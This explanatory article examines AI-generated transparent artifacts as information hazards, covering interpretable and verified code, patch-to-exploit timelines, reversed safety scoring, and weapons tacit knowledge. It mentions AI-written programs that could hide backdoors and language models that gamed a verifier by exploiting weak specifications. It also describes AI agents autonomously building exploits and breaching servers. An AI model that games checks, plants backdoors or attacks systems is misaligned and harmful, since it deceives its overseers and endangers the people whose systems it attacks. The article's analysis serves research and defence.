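# Transparent AI-generated artifacts as information hazards

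## Readable AI output and the hazard of true information

A transparent artifact is a program, proof, design or rule set that an AI system has made in a form people can read and check. Some AI safety researchers want people to deploy such artifacts in place of the AI models that write them, because the artifacts are easier to check. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are neural networks, which are enormous collections of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can read those numbers the way an engineer reads code. But when a network writes a program, an engineer can go through it line by line, correct it and sometimes prove that it will never do a particular thing.

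A reader who understands a program well enough to check it has also learned how it works. For some artifacts, such as an analysis of a software flaw or the design of a biological molecule, someone could use that understanding to cause harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a danger that comes from true information an information hazard. The size of the hazard depends a good deal on exactly what the reader can see.

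### Trust in the program without trust in the network

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, set out the idea in *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* (2023), a blog post that he introduced as "a bit of a thought dump". LLMs are large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. He began by contrasting mathematical proofs with chess moves. Anyone competent can check a proof without trusting the mathematician who found it, but to trust a chess move, one has to trust the player or be good at chess. Much of what people want from AI, in areas such as engineering or politics, resembles the chess move.

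The usual arrangement is a chain with three links:

training → neural network → output

A user can look for trust at any of them. Verifying every output defeats the purpose when the outputs are many or hard to judge. Examining the network, or understanding the training process well enough to trust whatever comes out of it, is hard. Skalse proposed to add a link:

training → neural network → interpretable program → output

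The network now writes a program that picks chess moves, instead of picking the moves itself, and people read the program. If they come to trust the program, they can trust its moves, including moves they could not have judged themselves, without having to settle whether the network was trustworthy.

Skalse's main example is a developer who wants a medical AI system that never recommends homeopathy. The developer can train a language model on human feedback and have testers try to provoke it into bad advice. After many failed attempts, the developer can be fairly confident but not certain, because nobody can try every input or understand what all the numbers inside the model do. Skalse proposes having the language model write an expert system instead, a program that reaches its conclusions by explicit rules. A reader might then be able to establish that no input will make the system recommend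 homeopathy. In 2023 he thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could already write a decent medical expert system with a little direction.

Commenters on the post doubted that this would scale. One objected that all known examples of intelligence, including brains and neural networks, are messy products of optimisation, and that none is an expert system. Skalse had already argued that if no readable program can do, say, a chief executive's job, then attempts to fully interpret a network that does the job must fail too. That may be right, but it gives no reason to think that either approach will succeed. Another commenter expected a large collection of ad hoc rules to break on unusual cases. Skalse replied that the main problem with such systems had been the labour they required (IBM's Watson took a team of experts four years), and that large numbers of AI programmers could supply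 it. He would also accept some loss of performance for transparency.

He conceded that the network must not put backdoors in the program that readers fail to notice. To rule out such backdoors, readers have to understand the program thoroughly, and they would need the same understanding to rebuild it or adapt it to another purpose.

In a related proposal, constructability, language models would build an AI system piece by piece in readable code, and reviewers would inspect each change before it is added, as software teams do now. Developers would release only the audited code and keep the models that wrote it confined to the laboratory.

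### Code with a proof attached

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants a stronger guarantee than careful reading can give. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that the strength of neural networks lies in learning. Once a network has found a good algorithm, they expected ordinary software to run it just as efficiently, so the deployed system would generally not need the network. They described two ways to extract the algorithm. A language model can write the code directly, much as a scientist expresses her understanding of falling objects in equations. Alternatively, a second AI system with access to every number inside the trained network can work out what the network does and rewrite it as code.

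In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compared the network to an inventor. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to code the method and would then verify the code, rather than put him on board to steer. Tegmark also conjectured that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge this way. The plan depends heavily on that conjecture, but the talk supports it with little more than the observation that people, unlike cats, can write down some of what they know.

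Verification in the strict sense begins with a person writing a specification, which states in a formal language the program's inputs, its outputs and the conditions that must hold. The AI system writes the program and a proof, a chain of logical steps showing that the program meets the specification for every allowed input. A verifier, a program that checks such proofs, then accepts or rejects the result. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the program and the proof but never the verifier. This rule is practical because verifiers can be very short. One for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python.

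In 2025, AI models were still writing formally verified software mostly for benchmarks. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) tested off-the-shelf language models on thousands of specifications, asking for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for verified software. A year later, AI models were doing comparable work on widely used software. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

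Mathematics has changed in the same way. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fills 129 pages and took months to verify. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude has now produced a version that a computer can check. The AI-assisted formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far too long for anyone to read, but researchers used verifiers to check its core logic within a day, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI写代码谁来兜底？* (2026).

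People read Skalse's artifact, while a machine can check Tegmark's and people may hardly read it at all. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which both co-wrote with other researchers, ranks a proof that people can follow above one that only a machine can follow. A footnote adds that the lower rank is enough for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the verifier.

People may learn something dangerous from an AI-generated artifact when they read it, and they keep reading even when a verifier has checked the artifact. They do so because a proof guarantees only what its specification states, and specifications have gaps. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis that Tegmark supervised, Tan (2026) trained language models by rewarding them for Dafny programs that a verifier accepted. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%,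 but the models had been exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the programs Tan intended. The verifier accepted bad programs along with good ones, so someone had to examine the programs and specifications to tell them apart. After Tan filtered out the weak tasks, training with several rounds of feedback raised the rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

Even if nobody has read an artifact yet, anyone who holds a copy for checking can also study it, alone or with an AI model's help.

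### How true information does harm

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that "arises from the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information ...". He set aside false information because the ways it causes harm are mostly obvious. He then classified the hazards by the form in which the information is transmitted, and four of these forms are relevant to readable artifacts.

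A data hazard is a risk created by spreading specific data. Bostrom's examples are a lethal pathogen's genetic sequence and a bomb's blueprint. In a pub quiz, the answer sheet is a data hazard if the quizmaster leaves it on the bar an hour before the start.

An idea hazard needs no such detail. For example, a quiz team that learns that every question comes from that morning's newspaper can buy the paper and prepare, even if no answers have leaked. Bostrom added that merely demonstrating that something is possible can have the same effect, because it makes others more likely to try to repeat the achievement and succeed.

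An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public. Suppose the answers to a pub quiz are in one of a dozen newspapers lying in the pub. Someone who mentions that page six of that paper is worth a look reveals none of the answers but saves the team a long search. Bostrom stressed this search because there are countless ways of doing harm, and an adversary has to find out which are promising. For a similar reason, he warned that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject can draw attention to it.

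A template hazard comes from an example that others copy, often without anyone explaining it. Suppose a quiz team wins every week because its members divide up the subjects before the first question, and the team at the next table watches and does the same. Bostrom's examples include a firm's internal processes, which a competitor might imitate, and bad role models.

A single readable program can pose several kinds of information hazard at once. It contains exact values and the principle that makes them work. Publishing it shows that somebody thought the problem worth solving, and others can imitate how it was built.

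### Six levels of disclosure

How much of this reaches a reader depends on how much of the result its owner discloses. Disclosure ranges from saying only that a result exists to releasing the full record of its discovery, and six levels are enough to distinguish the main cases. An invented example shows what each level adds. A bakery asks an AI model for a program that predicts when bread dough is ready for the oven, and the model writes one that works.

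1. *The result exists.* The bakery announces that it has such a program and says nothing more. A rival who had given up on the problem now knows that it has a solution, and has a reason to spend money on it again.

2. *Specification and measured performance.* The bakery publishes what the program takes in and how well it does: one temperature reading a minute, and a prediction that is right to within five minutes for 95 loaves in 100. The rival can now forget about cameras and scales, because temperature alone is evidently enough. The rival also has a mark to aim at, and will know when an attempt has reached it.

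3. *Use through a service.* Anyone may send in temperature readings and receive a time. Customers bake better bread without understanding why. A patient customer could collect thousands of readings and answers and fit an imitation to them, but the bakery can see the requests arriving and can close the account.

4. *An unreadable copy.* The bakery hands out the program in compiled form, which a computer can run and a person can hardly read. Users can now run it as often as they like, out of the bakery's sight, and pass it on. A specialist might recover part of the method by taking the compiled program apart, at some cost in time.

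5. *The readable artifact.* The bakery publishes the source code with its comments. The reader sees the rule itself: the program ignores how warm the dough is and follows how quickly it warms compared with the room. With that the reader can correct the program, adapt it to rye flour or yoghurt, or write it afresh from memory.

6. *The record of discovery.* The bakery adds the model's working notes, the versions that failed, the test data and the order in which the model tried things. The reader learns how to look for rules of this kind, and which dead ends to skip when the next problem is cheese.

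The reader acquires know-how between levels 4 and 5. Know-how is the understanding needed to make, change or repeat a thing rather than just run a copy of it. A user with the compiled program can only predict when bread dough is ready, while a reader of the source code can also adapt the program for purposes the bakery never considered.

The levels are numbered by how much the owner discloses, but the danger does not always increase with the level. For some results, the idea is nearly all a capable rival needs, so one who hears the news at level 1 can work out the rest. For others, almost all the work remains even after the goal is stated precisely, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, which Fermat stated in 1637 and Wiles proved in 1995.

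### Inspectability and containment

Inspectability is how well people can read an artifact and check what it does. Containment means keeping hazardous know-how from people who would misuse it. Nobody needs containment for the dough program, but somebody might want both for a program that finds weaknesses in other people's software, and there the two goals conflict.

Levels 2 to 4 allow some checking. An inspector can read the published figures, query the service or run the compiled copy on a thousand batches of dough, but still not know what the program will do with the next one. Skalse's guarantee about homeopathy covers every input, so it requires seeing the rules. Tegmark's guarantee requires a proof. A proof can be about compiled code, as Anthropic's proofs are, but it also explains why the code behaves as it does, so a reader can learn from it too.

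*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes the same difficulty outside AI as two problems. The copy problem is that anyone who shares information gives the recipient control over its use. The bundling problem is that one fact is often hard to share, or to believe, without others attached to it. A driver's licence shows a doorman a name and an address when he needs only proof of age, but a birthday cut out of the licence would not convince him. Similarly, a software inspector wants to know only whether the program meets its specification, but receives the whole design.

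Trask and colleagues thought such barriers were less fundamental than they often appear, and cryptographers have built zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Without such a method, checking requires level 5, at which the inspector also gains know-how. An inspector who has read the bakery's code closely enough to vouch for it could reproduce it.

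## How a readable fix teaches an attack

Software companies face the conflict between inspectability and containment whenever they repair a security flaw. They release a patch, a change to the program's code, and the people who depend on the program have good reasons to read it. Customers want to know that the patch fixes the flaw and breaks nothing else. Programmers who copied the faulty code into another product have to make the same correction there. But the patch also shows where the flaw was, and every computer that has not yet installed it is still vulnerable.

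Suppose a railway publishes new software for its ticket machines. Someone compares it with the old software and finds one added line, which refuses any order for fewer than one ticket. Machines running the old software evidently accept an order for minus three tickets, and a dishonest reader will want to find out whether they pay out three fares. The old software may have been public for years without anyone noticing the mistake. The added line shows the reader where to look, which makes it an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. It is equally useful to the reader whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

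Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day while the software's maintainers do not know about it, and an N-day once it is public. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to do something the software should prevent, such as taking over the machine. The patch gap is the time between a patch's publication and its installation on a given computer. During that gap, an attacker can learn from the patch how to attack that computer.

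### Weeks of skilled work

Real patches are harder to read than the railway's. A company often ships many changes at once, and only a few of them concern security. An attacker who finds the right change must still work out how to reach the faulty code, and the first success is usually only a crash. To turn that crash into control of the machine, the attacker must defeat protections designed to prevent it. If the company keeps its source code secret, the attacker must do all this from compiled code, without the names and structure that make a program intelligible. Few people had the skill to do this, and those who did needed time.

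*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a post by researchers at Anthropic, gives some figures on how long N-days have taken to exploit. In 2020 the security firm Mandiant analysed 25 N-days and found that 16 had taken a month or more. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in Citrix's networking products, appeared after about two weeks. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft issued the relevant patch. WannaCry is a poor measure of how long working out an exploit from a patch takes, because its makers used an exploit that others had stolen from the US National Security Agency and put online. It better illustrates the patch gap, since many machines still lacked the patch two months later.

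### Anthropic's measurement

To find out how far language models had shortened the work, Xiao and colleagues tested six of Anthropic's Claude models, with the safeguards on the public ones turned off. The strongest was Claude Mythos Preview. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic had kept this model from general release partly because it could build complete attacks from the flaws it found.

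The first test used 18 patches to the JavaScript engine in Mozilla's Firefox browser, whose source code is public. The engine runs the programs embedded in web pages. Each model received the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and did not see the original report of the flaw. It first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one, which would show that it had found the right flaw. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a secret file that the engine normally can't access, again only on the old version.

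The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft disclosed them in January and February 2026, after every model's training data ended. Windows source code is secret, so the models worked from the compiled code, an automatic reconstruction of the source, a comparison of the code before and after the fix, and Microsoft's short public advisory. To succeed fully, a model had to start as an ordinary user and gain complete control of the machine.

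Each model had three attempts at each flaw. The table gives the number of flaws on which the two strongest models succeeded at least once.

| Task | Flaws tested | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash the Firefox engine | 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Build a working Firefox exploit | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Crash Windows | 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Take full control of Windows | 21 | 8 | 0 |

Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one Firefox exploit each, and the other two models built none. Opus 4.5, an earlier model, had crashed the engine for only two of the 18 flaws.

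Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes, its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight exploits in roughly 12 hours. On Windows, the first crash took 31 minutes, and all 18 came within six hours at a total cost of about $2,200. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model usage, or about $2,000 each. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). To check whether the crashes were due to luck, Xiao and colleagues gave three models 50 attempts at each Firefox flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on one.

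The times somewhat understate how long the work usually takes, because each is the fastest of three attempts and the Windows times omit about two hours of preparatory processing. Mythos Preview also failed to build an exploit for more than half of the patches in both tests. The exploits it did build fall short of a real attack. The Firefox test ran the engine without the full browser's further protections, which an attacker would normally have to break through. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine.

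Xiao and colleagues' experiment does not quite support their conclusion that a lone operator with no special expertise can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. Specialists at Anthropic built the test environment, and no novice took part. No human experts attempted the same 39 flaws, so the comparison with weeks of human work relies on different flaws, from earlier years. Even so, the gap between weeks and hours is too large for these weaknesses to explain. It remains uncertain how many more people can now carry out an attack.

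### When the reader is another AI

People who publish technical material can take some comfort in how few readers can follow it. Microsoft makes a similar judgment in its advisories when it rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. It had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 13 of those 14 and took full control through one of the "unlikely" ones. Xiao and colleagues observed that Microsoft had calibrated its ratings to human researchers. An administrator who uses such ratings to decide which patches can wait is relying on exploits being hard to develop, which may not be true for an AI.

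On the scale of disclosure levels, a compiled Windows patch is at level 4, an unreadable copy. People acquire most of the know-how only at level 5, but Mythos Preview acquired enough at level 4 to build eight exploits. It also built eight with source code, but the two tests differ in too many ways for the match to mean much. Opus 4.8 built two exploits with source code and none without it, so keeping source code secret may still slow down an attacker who has a weaker model.

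Sometimes an AI model needs much less than a patch to find an exploit. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, whose own AI agents found an exploit when he knew only "roughly what it was about". He could have used it well before the public patch came out. Almost all the help came at level 1, the news that a flaw exists. This is one person's experience with one flaw. But maintainers of open-source software often agree to keep quiet about a flaw while they prepare a repair, and such agreements work badly if a rumour is enough for an AI model to find an exploit.

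Attackers have started to use AI in this way. In November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group described a system it had found on an attacker's exposed server (Riley, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, 2026). The system continuously compared popular web software before and after each patch announcement. When it identified a likely flaw, it drafted and ran an exploit without human involvement, which Google had never seen attackers do before. The server also held data from victims, which suggests that the operator had succeeded somewhere. However, it held other attack tools too, and Riley's account does not establish whether the AI system or one of those tools was responsible.

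An exploit is only one step in an attack. The attacker must also find vulnerable machines, deliver the exploit to them and avoid detection, and Xiao and colleagues measured none of this. A campaign in late August and early September 2026 gives some idea of how much these steps still slow an attacker down. It targeted print management servers made by PaperCut, which many schools and offices use. Attackers had already exploited two flaws in the software as zero-days, and within a day of their disclosure, security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after the disclosure, one operator set a few hundred AI agents to work. According to *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the agents wrote exploits, assembled a list of targets and broke into the first victim, all in under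 four hours. *Agents Gone Wild*, an analysis by GreyNoise, the security company that tracked the campaign, counted 440 affected servers in 48 countries, with eleven organisations breached in 26 seconds.

Ezra and Zhang add that the operator used a cheap open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview could not have prevented that. Such a restriction delays wider access to similar capabilities. Poireault reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute estimates open-weight models trail frontier models in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. Mythos Preview reached its first outside users in April 2026, so on that estimate open-weight models should have caught up with it between August and November.

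### The patch gap

An attacker who learns about a flaw from its patch can exploit it only on machines that lack the patch. The harm from publishing the patch therefore depends on how long those machines stay unpatched.

For open-source software, part of the gap comes before anyone can install the fix. Mozilla publishes a fix in its code repository first and ships it to users in a later release. For the patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait was 19 days. If Mythos Preview had started work when the first patch it exploited became public, it would have finished 18 days before Mozilla released the fixed version of Firefox. Mozilla has since moved its smaller releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

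Microsoft publishes the patch and the update together, so the gap for its products depends on how quickly customers install the update. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices, and forces a restart on day 11. Organisations usually take longer. The credit rating agency Moody's found that they took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days for other flaws, according to Poireault. Those data are from February 2026 and may be out of date. Verizon's 2026 study of more than 13,000 organisations, as summarised by Google Cloud, found that they had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Hospitals and factories are in a worse position, because medical devices and industrial control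 systems often have fixed maintenance windows or must keep running.

A subtraction shows why the repair time matters so much:

time exposed = time to repair − time to exploit

If an exploit takes 63 days and the repair takes 87, a machine is exposed for 24 days. If the exploit takes a few hours, the machine is exposed for nearly all of the 87 days. After that, faster AI models can add almost nothing, while each day that the owner saves on the repair removes a day of exposure. (The 63 days is Mandiant's time-to-exploit figure for 2018–19. It describes different flaws from the 87 days, so the sum is only an illustration.)

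*The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), a personal web page that collects Mandiant's figures, gives 44 days for 2020, 32 for 2021–22, five for 2023, minus one for 2024 and an estimated minus seven for 2025. Most of the fall had happened by 2023, before language models could do this sort of work, so it is not a good measure of AI's influence. A negative number means that attacks typically began before a patch was available, and in those cases attackers cannot have learned of the flaw from the patch.

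Heaton (2026), a technology consultant, used the US government's list to reach a very different number in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*. Across 1,656 flaws, the median time from publication to confirmed exploitation was 272 days. About 13% had confirmation by the day of publication, and 47% took more than a year. The method exaggerates the delay because it counts up to the day the government listed a flaw, which can be long after the first attack. The list also began only in 2021, so every older flaw on it shows a long gap. But the result is a useful correction to the Mandiant series, which describes how soon attackers begin. Attackers keep exploiting old flaws, and a patch can remain instructive for years if enough machines never install it.

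Attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to more recent Google data reported by Markovic (2026) in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. Google's researchers attributed most of the growth to N-days. They thought attackers might now find it more efficient to have AI analyse patches and announcements than to look for new flaws, but Greig's report on the same study, *Google* (2026), shows that they had not measured this. Zero-days also rose, from an average of eight a month to 11. If the two counts cover the same flaws, about 88 of the 141 in 2026 were zero-days, and N-days rose from roughly 31 in twelve months to 53 in eight. On these figures, patch reading could explain much of the increase, but most exploited flaws were still ones that attackers knew about before the maintainers did.

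### Whether defenders gain more

Many security researchers would say that the case for readable fixes still holds. Attackers take an interest in very few of them. Google saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Flaws that AI systems discover do not seem much more dangerous in this respect, since attackers had exploited about 1% of them by July. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck told Poireault, for *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026), that AI was so far helping research more than exploitation. Defenders also have the same models. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in a single release, Firefox 150, as Ars Technica reported in *Mozilla* (2026).

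The percentages count flaws, however, and a single flaw can do a lot of damage. The PaperCut campaign used only two. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Its disclosure gave customers the chance to protect themselves, but one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days, and five more groups within seven. Mozilla's 271 flaws show the benefit of finding flaws with AI, not the benefit of letting people read the fixes. Those fixes also gave attackers 271 more changes to study, although Firefox updates itself, so most users will have received them quickly.

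Attackers can use a readable fix sooner than defenders can. An attacker can act as soon as they understand it, while a defender must still test the patch, schedule it and restart the machines, and AI has so far done less to speed up those jobs. Defenders probably still benefit more when software updates itself within days. The argument for that is much weaker for a hospital's infusion pumps, whose owner may wait months for an update that attackers can study today.

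Withholding the patch would be worse for nearly everyone, because the flaw would remain on every machine for the next person who found it to exploit. Maintainers could publish the repair only in compiled form, but that would make it harder for honest readers to check, and Mythos Preview's eight Windows exploits suggest that it would delay a well-equipped attacker by only hours. It would be better to shorten the gap or have fewer flaws to patch. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical components in programming languages such as Rust, which prevent whole classes of memory errors.

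Installing a patch protects users against the attack it reveals, an advantage few other hazardous artifacts share. Someone who publishes a dangerous molecular design, for example, has no such protection to release with it.

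## Why a synthesis route or biological design is harder to use than to read

A dangerous molecular design is much harder to use than a software exploit, which is ready to run once written and free to copy. Someone who reads the design still has to make the molecule, which takes materials, equipment and skills the reader may not learn from the text. In 2026, two research teams published trials of how much AI models help beginners with such work, and their results seem to contradict each other.

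### Designs, and safety rules read backwards

A readable artifact may state hazardous information explicitly. A synthesis route lists the steps for making a substance, and a biological design specifies a gene or protein unit by unit. If the product is dangerous, the text is a data hazard in Bostrom's sense. Its owner will probably notice the hazard, because the text is entirely about that product.

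The danger in a safety rule is easier to overlook. A rule that identifies harmful things so that people can avoid them also identifies them for anyone who wants them. Suppose a skating club has a program that plans routes across a frozen lake. It proposes many routes, scores each one, keeps the best, varies them and starts again. The score is:

score = beauty of the view − 10 × risk of falling through the ice

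If someone changes the minus sign to a plus, the program will lead skaters to the thinnest ice on the lake. That person doesn't need to know anything about ice, because the club's engineers have already built their knowledge into the risk estimate.

Some drug-discovery software works in the same way. A generative model proposes molecules, and a scoring function rewards those that look useful as medicines and penalises those that look toxic. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported an experiment, prompted by a security conference on the misuse of such software, in which they rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. The model produced 40,000 potentially toxic molecules within six hours, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new structures with a higher predicted toxicity.

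Those predictions remain untested. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that the team synthesised none of the molecules, so the experiment showed how easy the reversal is but not how toxic the products are. Urbina and colleagues published it as a warning and withheld the operational details. Readers learned that the reversal works, how fast it runs and what kind of output it gives, which is roughly levels 1 and 2 on the scale of disclosure levels. The idea may have been the most useful part for someone who already had similar software.

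Whether a user can reverse a rule depends on the form in which they receive it. Readable source code shows users where the rule's sign is and lets them change it, while a service that returns only finished, low-toxicity suggestions does not.

A reversed rule can be a poor guide, though, because good safety rules err on the side of caution. If a rule flags 1,100 substances, of which 100 are truly dangerous, it may be an excellent safeguard, since its only drawback is 1,000 needless rejections. But someone who reverses it to find dangerous substances gets a list in which ten of every eleven entries are useless, and has to test them to find out which. A list of confirmed hazards would spare them that testing.

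Even a correct structure is of little use to most people. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* divides potential misusers by their resources. Ordinary people, with no training in chemistry and only consumer shops to buy from, could do almost nothing with a new structure. States can recruit specialists, gather materials on an industrial scale and work for years, and may be able to rebuild any dataset or model that others withhold. Committed, fairly knowledgeable individuals and small groups with some access to equipment fall between the two. The paper's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made a nerve agent and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Withholding a design probably matters most for groups like this, which might be able to make a substance they could not have designed.

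### What written instructions leave out

Aum Shinrikyo also tried to produce biological weapons and failed. Researchers who study such failures often attribute them to a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and cannot get from written instructions. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Most riders cannot say how they keep their balance, and children don't learn to ride from a list of rules. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, can be recorded in words, symbols or computer files and shared without the people who have it.

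The best-known study of tacit knowledge in weapons programmes concerns nuclear bombs. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published it as an article in 1995, and MacKenzie reprinted it almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996). They drew on the history of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories, and how the bomb spread to other countries.

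The physicists who set up Los Alamos expected the design work to be easy. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, wrote in 1942 that the theoretical problems needed perhaps three experienced people and as many younger ones. By 1945 the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. The physicists had been largely right about the physics but had badly underestimated the engineering.

Other countries then tried to work from the results. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who was spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it. Even with some of the best physicists in Europe and Stalin's full support, they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also began by copying the American bomb, with help from scientists who had worked on it, and took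 longer than the Americans too.

The Soviet Union's four years do not measure missing skill alone, because it also had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, as Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledged in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. An American case without that complication is the Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952, which Dennis describes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal. Livermore's designers had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, and their first two tests still failed, one without even bringing down the tower that held the device. But they were also trying unconventional designs and materials, so experienced designers might have failed too.

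The simulation programs described in the interviews are closer to a transparent artifact. By the 1980s, American designers had put much of what they knew into these programs, which ran from 100,000 to a million lines. The designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs accounted for 95% of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only half, and that a prediction within 25% of the measured result was "pretty good". Knowing when to distrust a program took judgement. Dennis reports that the laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a designer with that judgement, and that the country never had more than about 50 such designers. A rival who stole a program would have had a laboratory's explicit knowledge without the people who could judge when its predictions were wrong.

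Biological designs may be even harder to use. For *Barriers to bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and examined archives. She found that weapons programmes rarely achieved the expected results, however much their backers spent. Living organisms behave unpredictably because they respond to their surroundings and to how people handle them, so working with them takes more specialised experience. A review by the physician Amesh Adalja, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015), lists her cases as the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and Aum Shinrikyo. Adalja had often told audiences that making such weapons was fairly easy, and her book gave him his first satisfying answer when they asked why no large attack had happened.

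MacKenzie and Spinardi gave three reasons not to overstate their case: later programmes know from earlier ones how hard the task is, relevant skills can come from civilian industry, and someone might find a simpler route to a crude weapon. Dennis judged that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. That delay gives others time to notice and respond.

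Tacit knowledge can also become explicit or be built into a machine. When PCR, a method for copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Now laboratories buy a PCR machine, and users need training only on the machine. In a 2024 podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley nevertheless argued that new technologies and AI do not overcome the knowledge barrier, because new tools require new expertise. That was a reasonable reading of the history, but there was little direct evidence about AI at the time.

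### Beginners at a computer

Unlike a document, an AI model can answer questions. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) noted that a chatbot can combine many sources and adapt an explanation to a beginner. It can also mention factors that the user did not know to ask about. To measure the effect of this help, researchers estimate uplift, which is how much a given source of help increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. They usually test people on harmless tasks that require similar skills.

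*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift on problems that people can solve at a desk. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one long task, either with or without AI. The problems came from eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Everyone could search the internet. Those working with AI could also use several models from mid-2025 or earlier, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

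The models raised the beginners' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues described this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The improvement is large by either measure, and the 95% range for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, excludes a small effect.

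On a test of practical virology, beginners with AI scored 27.7%, beginners without it scored 5.1%, and experts who could search the internet but not use AI scored 22.2%. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas Zhang and colleagues designed the study to give beginners ample time.

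Models often scored higher alone than when beginners used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% without human help, while beginners using models scored 25.3%, apparently because the beginners did not know which answers to trust. Even when they said they were completely certain, beginners with AI were right only about 45% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge that has historically limited biological weapons. Their results support the part about expertise but provide little evidence about tacit knowledge, because the study included no laboratory work, which the researchers left as an open question.

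### Beginners in a laboratory

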